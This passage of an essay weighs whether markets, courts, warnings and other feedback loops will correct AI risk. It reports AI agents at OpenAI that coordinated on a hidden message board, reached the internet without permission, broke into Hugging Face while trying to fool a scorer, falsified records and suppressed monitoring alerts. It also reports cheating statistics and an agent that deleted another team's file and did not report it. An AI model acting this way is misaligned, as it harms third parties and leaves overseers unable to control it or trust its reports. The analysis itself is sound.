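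Reports of the damage conflict. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, describes mass activity soon after the release and many servers running outdated versions. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no mass attacks by late October, but Ferreira wrote in early November that the attack was ravaging servers. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether it had been a real emergency or an overreaction. If the repairs worked, it is hard to tell how much damage they prevented, as with the year-2000 fault.

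Better figures exist for Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use AI to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws in open-source programs, whose code anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, which found that in early November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic counts 629 fixes because it includes those by maintainers who never answered its reports.

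Anthropic's count gives a fairer trend. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that the company had disclosed 1,596 flaws by May 22 and knew of fixes for 97. By November 2, it had disclosed 5,087 and knew of fixes for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known fix had doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one had tripled from 1,499 to 4,458, because Anthropic disclosed about 21 flaws a day while maintainers fixed about three.

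This backlog is less alarming if many of the reports describe minor problems or none. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six were minor. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has a reason to be critical. The ledger also leaves out repairs that companies such as Microsoft make to their own products.

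Still, AI has made flaws much easier to find without making them equally easy to check and repair. Anthropic says it is held back by the need for people to confirm its findings, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. Checking first seems to help. KIberblick's own small project tests every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 reports. Better detection of dangerous behaviour in AI systems could create a similar backlog unless companies also hire people to investigate and fix what the detectors find.

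### The people who do the correcting

In several of these cases, people who refused to assume that society would correct the danger helped to correct it. Rowland spent years arguing for a ban on CFCs while the industry attacked his work. He asked what use a predictive science was if people only waited for its predictions to come true. The geochemist Clair Patterson campaigned against lead from the 1960s and lost research funding. Both dangers would have been corrected later if Rowland and Patterson had trusted society to act without them.

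Financial markets have a similar problem. In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if share prices already reflected all available information, nobody could profit by gathering more. Investors would then stop gathering it, and prices would no longer reflect it. Markets partly solve this problem because an investor who keeps doing research while others stop can make a lot of money. Someone who works on the ozone layer because they doubt society will fix it gains much less. Everyone shares the benefit of their work, so others have less reason to replace the people who stop.

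The claim that society will correct AI risk can still be true if it counts the work of people who are worried about that risk. But the prediction can fail if those people hear it and stop working on the problem.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

A self-defeating prediction changes what people do in a way that makes it less likely to come true. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the example of climate scientists. If their warnings lead governments to cut emissions, the worst outcomes become less likely. But if the scientists' forecasts already assume those cuts, they may weaken the concern that leads governments to make them. Schubert similarly says that a warning about what would happen if nobody acted is not very frightening, because people know that somebody usually will. A prediction that disaster will happen may do more to prevent it.

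This need not make accurate prediction impossible. Suppose an expert publishes a probability p of disaster, and people take more precautions the higher it is, so that the true probability is

f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p.

A published forecast of 60 percent lowers the true risk to 30 percent, and a forecast of 10 percent leaves it at 55 percent, but a forecast of 40 percent produces a risk of 40 percent. A commenter on the same post pointed out that there is always a forecast that matches the resulting risk if the true risk changes continuously with the forecast.

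An accurate forecast may not exist if the response to it is all or nothing. Suppose a government acts only when the forecast is at least 50 percent, and acting cuts the risk from 60 percent to 5. Every forecast below 50 percent is then too low, and every forecast of 50 percent or more is too high. The post proposes a conditional prediction instead, in which the expert says that the risk is 60 percent if the government does nothing and 5 percent if it acts. Both numbers can be right whatever the government decides.

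Conditional predictions would also clarify some disagreements about AI. Two forecasters might accept these figures, but one might think the government has a 90 percent chance of acting and the other only 10 percent. Their overall estimates would then be 10.5 and 54.5 percent, even though they agree about the technology and disagree only about how people will respond.

Schubert warns that optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating. In the continuous example, if an expert forecasts a 10 percent risk and everyone is reassured, the actual risk is more than 50 percent.

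### The confidence trap

The political theorist David Runciman thinks that surviving crises makes democracies complacent. In *The Confidence Trap* (2013), he examined seven crises between 1918 and 2008. Democracies often look chaotic, but they tend to survive because they can abandon failing leaders and policies. Their citizens and politicians learn from this that the system will cope, so they put off difficult reforms and take more risks, which helps to bring on the next crisis. Democracies also struggle to recognise a serious crisis, because people in them are always warning of one.

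The years before 2008 fit this account well. Many economists believed that central banks had largely brought recessions under control, and banks borrowed heavily on the assumption that good times would last. But Runciman's crises are hand-picked, like the cases above, and complacency is easy to find before a crisis once we know the crisis came. Democracies also learn useful lessons, as when regulators made banks hold more capital against losses after 2008.

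Smaller cases give clearer evidence of the trap. One is the experiments in which people took fewer precautions after a near miss. Another is the recovery of the ozone layer. WMO (2026) called atmospheric monitoring essential in the same bulletin that reported one of the smallest ozone holes in recent decades. Yet *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports the WMO's warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. Whether the network is shrinking because of complacency or just tight budgets, the loss weakens the part of the loop that detected the illegal CFC-11.

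How much a belief in self-correction weakens the correction therefore depends on who has to act. A manufacturer who thinks the world will never run out of copper still uses less when the price doubles. Voters who think the ozone problem has solved itself have little reason to pay for the instruments that would show them they were wrong. Despair can do similar harm, since people who think a disaster is certain have no reason to pay for prevention. Rowland and Patterson believed people could solve the problem but did not expect them to do so without being pushed.

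## Whether warnings come early enough to act on

Clair Patterson could campaign against leaded petrol for decades because lead did its damage slowly. Many people who expect society to correct AI risk think there will also be time to respond to AI. They expect weak AI systems to misbehave before strong ones exist, and to be bad at hiding it. People would then see these failures while they are small and fix the cause before anyone builds a system that could do irreversible harm. A limited and visible failure that reveals a larger danger is called a warning shot.

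In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, said that if progress is gradual, people should see any real problem "well before the point where it's catastrophic". They would then have time to look for solutions, and would "presumably or hopefully" not go on building systems that kept failing. The hedge matters because people can see a failure clearly and still carry on. Garfinkel also said in 2020 that there were no examples so far, but there are some now.

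### Why correction may work

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considers what would happen if AI systems tried to gain power that nobody meant them to have. He calls it "correction" when people notice this and stop it. Correction would be easy if a laboratory saw a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shut it down, but much harder if the system had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

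Carlsmith thinks correction might well be enough to avert catastrophe. Weak systems are easier to stop, and they are worse at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch. Researchers can also provoke misbehaviour in settings they are confident they can control. Even if later systems steal money or seize infrastructure, people may contain each failure, and by then they will have better defences, some built with AI.

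A serious incident could also lead to changes beyond the system that caused it. Companies might recall products, legislatures might pass laws, and governments might sign treaties. Carlsmith points out that people have given up or limited technologies that we would have expected them to pursue, based on a simple look at the incentives. Nuclear accidents helped turn countries such as the United States away from nuclear power, fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and nobody clones human beings.

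Nuclear power shows that a frightening accident can change an industry quickly. In March 2011, four days after the earthquake that wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan, the German government ordered the country's seven oldest reactors to shut down. But Carlsmith himself thinks the American retreat from nuclear power may have done more harm than good. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania killed nobody, whereas air pollution from coal, the main alternative, killed many people every year. Public fear drove the correction, and it was a poor measure of the danger. Utilities also lost little by retreating, because they could burn coal or gas instead and high costs had already led them to cancel many reactors. A company that gave up its most advanced AI systems would lose much more.

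### How people could see the warnings and still fail

Carlsmith thinks it would be overoptimistic to rely on warning shots, even if progress is gradual. People may recognise a problem without knowing how to solve it, and then patch the symptom. Suppose a company penalises a model for each lie it catches. Training can teach models to do whatever earns a good grade, so the model may learn to avoid only the lies the company can detect. The company would then stop seeing lies, even though the underlying fault remained.

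More capable systems are better at predicting what people will catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this year's systems misbehave 100 times and people notice 90 percent of it, while next year's misbehave 200 times and people notice only 30 percent. Recorded incidents would fall from 90 to 60 even though the true number doubled, and a company could sincerely report that safety was improving. Carlsmith adds that the period of visible failures might be very short or might never happen. A system that understands why power would be useful may already understand why it should avoid getting caught.

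The same warning will also persuade some people but not others. Suppose an incident is ten times more likely if AI is seriously dangerous than if it isn't. Someone who thought the chance of serious danger was 30 percent should raise that to about 81 percent. Someone who started at 1 percent should move only to about 9 percent, and may reasonably oppose an expensive response. A law usually needs the support of people who started out sceptical.

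Carlsmith finds it plausible that one day nearly every cautious developer will know that existing systems are liable to seek power, and that other people will use those systems anyway, for profit or military advantage. Precautions cost money and may make a system less useful, drawbacks that AI researchers call an alignment tax. Companies that take precautions fall behind unless somebody makes their competitors take them too. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and emissions were still rising when Carlsmith wrote. He grants that AI could do harm faster and that the harm could be easier to trace to its source, which should make it easier to respond.

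Finally, if AI systems increasingly do the work of improving AI, their abilities could grow so quickly that people have little time to learn from one failure before a larger one follows. In 2021 Carlsmith put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent.

### A toy model of delay

A simple model shows how delay limits correction. Let x(t) be the amount by which harm exceeds a tolerable level. Left alone, it grows at rate a. People push it down with strength k, but they respond to the harm of τ months ago, because it takes them that long to notice, agree and act:

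dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ).

With no delay, any k greater than a brings the harm down. With a delay of τ, the harm dies away only if aτ is less than 1 and k lies between a and an upper limit, according to a theorem the mathematician N. D. Hayes published in 1950. If k is below a, the correction cannot keep up with growth. If k is above the upper limit, each correction overshoots by more than the last, as in Wiener's loop with λ = 1.5.

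At the upper limit, the harm swings up and down for ever without growing or shrinking, so x = cos(ωt) for some ω. Substituting this into the equation gives

a = k·cos(ωτ) and ω = k·sin(ωτ),

and dividing one by the other gives

aτ = ωτ / tan(ωτ).

The tangent of an angle between zero and a right angle is larger than the angle, so aτ must be less than 1. A correction can therefore work only if the delay is shorter than 1/a, or about 1.44 times the doubling time, however strong the correction is. At half that limit, k can be anywhere from 1 to about 2.5 times a. At nine-tenths of it, k must be between 1 and about 1.17 times a.

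Nobody knows how fast the danger from AI is growing, but METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has measured how fast their abilities are growing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, most of which involve software. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The table shows what the model would imply if harm doubled every 3.6 months, every seven months (METR's March 2025 estimate for time horizons), or every two years.

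| Doubling time of harm | Longest delay a correction can bear | Growth during an 18-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 5.2 months | 32 times |
| 7 months | 10.1 months | 5.9 times |
| 24 months | 34.6 months | 1.7 times |

Suppose harm doubles every 3.6 months and a response takes 18 months. By the time people respond to one unit of harm, it has doubled five times, to 32 units. If they compensate with a very strong correction, k = 32a, the harm stops growing at once and disappears about five months later. But the correction keeps growing because it is based on the harm from 18 months earlier, and by month 36 it has pushed x about 2,500 units below the tolerable level. In practice, this might mean banning a great deal of harmless technology and provoking a backlash.

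These time-horizon figures do not forecast risk, because a model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. Better training can make a more capable model behave better. The danger might also grow in jumps instead of doubling smoothly.

People can also escape the limit through foresight. The people in the model respond only to old harm, but real people can estimate how much it has grown since and allow for the corrections already under way. They can also act before there is any harm, as programmers did with the year-2000 fault. But a good estimate depends on knowing the growth rate. Someone who assumed a doubling time of seven months when the true figure was 3.6 would underestimate the harm after 18 months by a factor of more than five. People can also slow the growth itself, for example by pausing the training of new systems, which lowers a and allows a longer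 delay.

### Whether slow adoption leaves time

Harm may grow much more slowly than AI's abilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. They argue that adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners first had to rearrange buildings designed around a single steam engine. They also expect people to trust a system with consequential decisions only after it has worked well in less important work.

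If they are right, the last row of the table may be closest to the truth. When harm doubles every two years, a response that takes 18 months is well within the limit. Much of the disagreement about whether society has time is therefore about a, the rate at which harm grows.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan updated the argument. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI's effects are felt. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

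This is a good argument about harms that depend on adoption. A hospital that has not bought an AI system can't lose patients to the system's mistakes. But an AI system can also do harm before any customer adopts it, while its developer is still testing it, as happened in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke into it from inside OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

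| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal server |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team sees some of this |
| July 4–5 | Heavy use by agents crashes the server, and OpenAI's security team begins to investigate |
| July 8 | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the server, and agents set up a new message board on it |
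| July 10–13 | Agents find exposed passwords and break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover what its agents have been doing |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |

In this case the warnings came early, but the people who could act on them did not understand them. The alert came 68 days after the first note. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the crash in July did not know about the message board. The security team accidentally wiped the board when it rebuilt the server, and the tests then continued. OpenAI already had monitoring software that reads models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. The company later found that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

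OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible as set. They soon worked out how to generate the correct answers, but expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of the attackers were trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they expected, so the attack gained them nothing.

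Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. Others had doubts and joined anyway. One had reasoned that it should not harm real systems, but dropped the objection when another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

The investigation was independent but narrow. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential information, though METR says this left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the report. The investigators also had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Greenblatt (2026), a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists what they did not examine, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would work. The evidence on those questions comes mainly from OpenAI.

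### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI called the incident a warning shot and responded within weeks. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI said it was also slowing down because a coming model, Astra, might be extremely good at attacking computer systems.

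OpenAI also isolated its test systems more strictly and extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitoring raises a top-level alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company began training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents.

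On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large training run, 38 days after announcing its agents' role in the attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, rated Astra's ability to attack computer systems as "Critical", the first time OpenAI had given a model that rating, and said the safeguards were good enough to release Astra soon.

The best evidence that the changes worked is a test OpenAI built from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the attack. The test tempted models to break into the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests when OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. The more capable model behaved better on this test, which is a reason not to assume that more capable models are more dangerous. But the test closely resembles the failure OpenAI had just worked to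 prevent, so the changes may have fixed that failure without fixing its underlying cause. On September 9, OpenAI added a caution to its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

A new problem appeared within weeks. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. The company found and reported this, so part of the process worked, but the monitoring was one of its main responses to the July attack.

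### What changed outside OpenAI

Other companies did not have to follow OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, said it did not need to slow down. OpenAI therefore bears an alignment tax that its competitors may not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found evidence of its own models breaking into real systems during tests, which weakens the explanation that its safeguards might already have been better. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let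 independent researchers investigate the worst of them.

Governments moved more slowly than OpenAI. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16 for misleading and endangering the public. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. Bonta wants a court to order the company to change those practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI replied that it has been open about what happened and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

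The lawsuit came 118 days after OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. If harm doubled every 3.6 months, it would have more than doubled by then, and a contested case can easily take years. By early December, members of Congress had proposed several bills to regulate advanced AI, but none had become law. The warning shot had changed how one company trains and tests its models and had led to legal action against it, but had not yet produced a new federal rule for the industry.

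The lawsuit brought out more information. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after disclosing only 27 to the public. If true, most of the warnings had not reached the people who would need to act on them.

### Whether the next warning will be visible

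Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, thinks the attack might be the last clear warning. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra compared it with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it passed. In the July attack, over a thousand agents worked together for days, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. She judged this to be more than halfway from the earlier cheating to a full AI takeover. She expected that within about six months, agents would be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company, which they might use to influence the company's later models.

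"More than halfway" is an impression, because nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover. One reader replied that most of the ways AI systems might seize power would not be available within six months. Another read the essay as predicting only the hidden operation in that time, with a takeover coming much later, if at all.

Cotra's point about visibility has better support. The agents tried to disguise their cheating, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators studied contained false records of what an agent had done. These were small tests and easy to spot. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they seldom seemed to want to deceive people. Cotra thinks they could easily have been much harder to catch if they had been trying to fool human investigators, and that companies could play down what they find. In July, the agents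 attacked another company, which noticed the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If agents stay inside the company that built them, there will be no outside victim to raise the alarm.

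## Markets, liability and insurance

Hugging Face had a strong reason to report the break-in because it was the victim. Many people expect markets to correct AI risk similarly. They think dangerous AI will cost somebody money, and that person will act whether or not they worry about civilisation. "The market" could mean customers who leave unsafe products, investors who avoid dangerous companies, courts that make companies pay for harm, or insurers that demand precautions. Someone who trusts these processes could answer the first four of the six questions as follows.

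| Process | What it keeps in bounds | Who detects the danger | Why they act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Faults that spoil the product | Users | They want something that works | Switch to a competitor |
| Investors | Losses to a company or the economy | Traders and analysts | Profit | Sell, or refuse new funding |
| Courts | Harm to people who can sue | Victims and their lawyers | Compensation | Order the company to pay |
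| Insurers | Claims on their policies | Underwriters | They want to limit losses | Raise premiums, require precautions or refuse cover |

Carlsmith gives the encouraging example of drug companies, which compete hard and gain a lot from being first, yet have not raced to the bottom on safety. He suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may have raised the minimum level of safety. The industry's history suggests that regulation was a large part of the cause. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, without testing whether it was safe, and it killed more than 100 people. Customers and courts could already punish companies for selling dangerous drugs, but that had not made this company run a simple test. The next year, Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

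### Customers

In April 2025 customers helped to correct a fault in ChatGPT within days. An update that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25 made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users and agree with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

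This loop does well on all six questions. Users could see the fault, they disliked it, and they could easily go elsewhere. OpenAI still had the old version, and most of the harm was reversible.

But customers had also helped cause the fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it added one afterwards.

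Four months later, in August 2025, customers made the opposite complaint. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users protested that they missed the older model's warmth. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within about a day. Both times the company responded quickly to what customers wanted, but what customers want is not always good for them.

Customers can also respond only to problems they notice, such as a wrong answer or a lost file. They do not see what the same model does for a stranger who wants to build a weapon, and they may not realise that a model has only appeared to do a job. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs each in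 these tests, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1 percent of the time and Claude 4.7 Opus 9.1 percent, and that most of the models did not admit it when asked.

Agents have also hidden things from real users. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which includes only cases that somebody caught, lists 44 in which an agent clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and did something deceptive.

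Independent testing can give customers some of the information they lack. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It shows how often each of 20 models cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, so developers cannot easily train a model to pass them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

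The tracker is only days old, so it is too early to tell from sales whether buyers respond to it. Evidence from other industries is mixed. In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades, and the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by about 20 percent. Later researchers found no clear effect once they accounted for a salmonella outbreak that had raised admissions before the grades were introduced.

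Buyers have a reason to care about cheating, because they pay for work that only looks done. Suppose a model that cheats on 0.8 percent of tasks costs $3 a task, and one that cheats on 62.8 percent costs $1. The safer model is worth the extra $2 if each cheat costs the buyer more than about $3.23. But if nine-tenths of the damage falls on other people, each cheat has to do more than about $32 of total damage before the buyer gains by switching.

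The buyer of a model bears almost none of the damage from the most serious harms. Gray Swan also measures how often a single attack gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. The rate is 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A firm that wants a model to answer customers' emails has almost no commercial reason to pay for the lower rate.

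Carlsmith expects companies to hold back systems that obviously fail, since nobody would find them useful. He worries more about systems that are extremely useful and behave well in every test, but would seek power in some untested situation. Customers would ask for such a system.

### Investors

Investors can quickly identify who is to blame for a disaster. When the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, shares in Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, fell by about 12 percent that day, much more than shares in the other main contractors. The official inquiry took months to reach the same conclusion. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish mention this case in an online essay arguing that financial markets also contain information about advanced AI.

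They do not look for it mainly in share prices. As their academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), explains, rapid growth might raise the value of shares while a risk of extinction would lower it, so a given price could reflect many combinations of hope and fear. They look instead at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. A standard formula for these is

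r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (partly because they might die), g is expected economic growth, and σ is how strongly people prefer steady spending over time.

People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make everyone rich soon. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, raising expected growth from 2 to 30 percent a year raises the interest rate from 3 to 31 percent. People also have little reason to save if they expect AI to kill everyone soon. If someone who sees a 50 percent chance that humanity will be extinct next year borrows $10 at no interest, she expects to repay only $5 on average. She expects to gain from borrowing at any rate below 100 percent.

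At the end of 2022, the real interest rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6 percent. The model in Chow and colleagues' essay gave a rate of 2.8 percent with no prospect of AI that transforms the economy, and 5.9 percent under a prominent forecast of when such AI would arrive. They concluded that investors either did not expect such AI soon or were badly wrong.

Even if this argument is right, society could not rely on interest rates to warn it of dangerous AI. In the same model, raising the chance that transformative AI is misaligned from 0 to 100 percent raises the interest rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent, so nobody could tell from a high rate whether investors expected AI to go well or to cause extinction. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) adds that rates could also rise because households race to own a share of the wealth AI creates.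 Unlike a copper shortage, which raises the price of copper in particular, a higher interest rate does not single out AI, since it makes borrowing more expensive for hospitals as well as data centres.

Recent evidence is just as hard to interpret. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower about six weeks later. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either investors' expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome (a disaster or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points.

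Taken literally, this would mean that faster progress in AI made investors expect less growth or fewer extreme outcomes. But Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations unrelated to danger. For example, the gains from AI might go to wealthy people who save much of them in safe bonds, or might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

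Real interest rates have risen since 2020, but probably not because of AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, study the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would hold once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point. But its movements in the three days around each major AI release add up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points, across four different measures.

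Investors who expect extinction also have little to gain by betting on it. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, and she bets $100 that interest rates will rise. If other investors recognise the danger while there is still time to spend the winnings, she gains $60. If humanity survives and rates do not rise, she loses $20. If AI kills everyone without warning, the bet makes no difference to her.

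Suppose other investors recognise the danger in time in only 10% of the cases that end in extinction. The bet is then worth 0.05 × $60 − 0.5 × $20, a loss of $7. If they recognise it in half of those cases, the bet is worth 0.25 × $60 − 0.5 × $20, a gain of $5. So the bet attracts only people who expect a fairly slow disaster, and prices may barely reflect the fears of those who expect a sudden one.

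Chow and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that it arises only if the disaster is very sudden and markets are slow to price it in. They add that people who expect extinction can benefit from borrowing and spending now, even if market prices never reflect the risk. This is correct in theory, but lenders limit how much anyone can borrow against a prediction. People who think humanity might survive may also keep saving, because they will need the money if it does.

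### Courts

Lawsuits have already helped change an AI product. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to go ahead. By October 2025 other families had sued, and senators were proposing to ban such chatbots for children. The company then announced it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

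Liability gives a company a reason to look for dangers that officials have not foreseen or written rules against, because the company may have to pay for harm of any kind. This works best when victims can identify who harmed them and the company can afford to compensate them.

Liability works much less well for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and a system it wants to release has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected cost to society is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only 0.001 × $500 billion, or $0.5 billion. Buying a $2 billion safeguard that removed the risk would make society $8 billion better off but the company $1.5 billion worse off.

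A company worth W that might cause a larger harm H bears only W/H of the expected cost, which is 5 percent in this example. Its maximum loss is the same for a $500 billion disaster as for one twenty times as large, and if everyone dies, no one is left to sue. Its managers would also lose their reputations, and perhaps their lives, so they may be more careful than these figures suggest.

A state can sue over a failure that did limited damage, as California has done over the Hugging Face attack. But the penalties normally reflect that failure, not the catastrophe it might have become.

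In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed holding AI developers liable for certain harms even if they had taken reasonable care. When a system caused a harm that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer had taken. Developers would also have to carry liability insurance, so that victims could recover more than the developer could pay.

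In the example, the company ignores $9.5 billion of the $10 billion expected cost. Suppose the same fault also has a 5 percent chance of causing a smaller accident that does $100 million of damage. To make the company take the whole risk into account, a court would have to charge it $9.5 billion ÷ 0.05, or $190 billion, after the smaller accident. The company could pay this, but if the chance of the smaller accident were only 1 percent, the damages would have to be $950 billion, and the company would again be unable to pay.

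Weil's proposal therefore depends on small accidents happening before a catastrophe. It does little about a misaligned system that behaves well until it can cause one. Enormous damages would also give companies a reason to hide small accidents, or to prevent them without removing the larger risk. To discourage the latter, Weil proposes higher damages where the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also make a catastrophe less likely.

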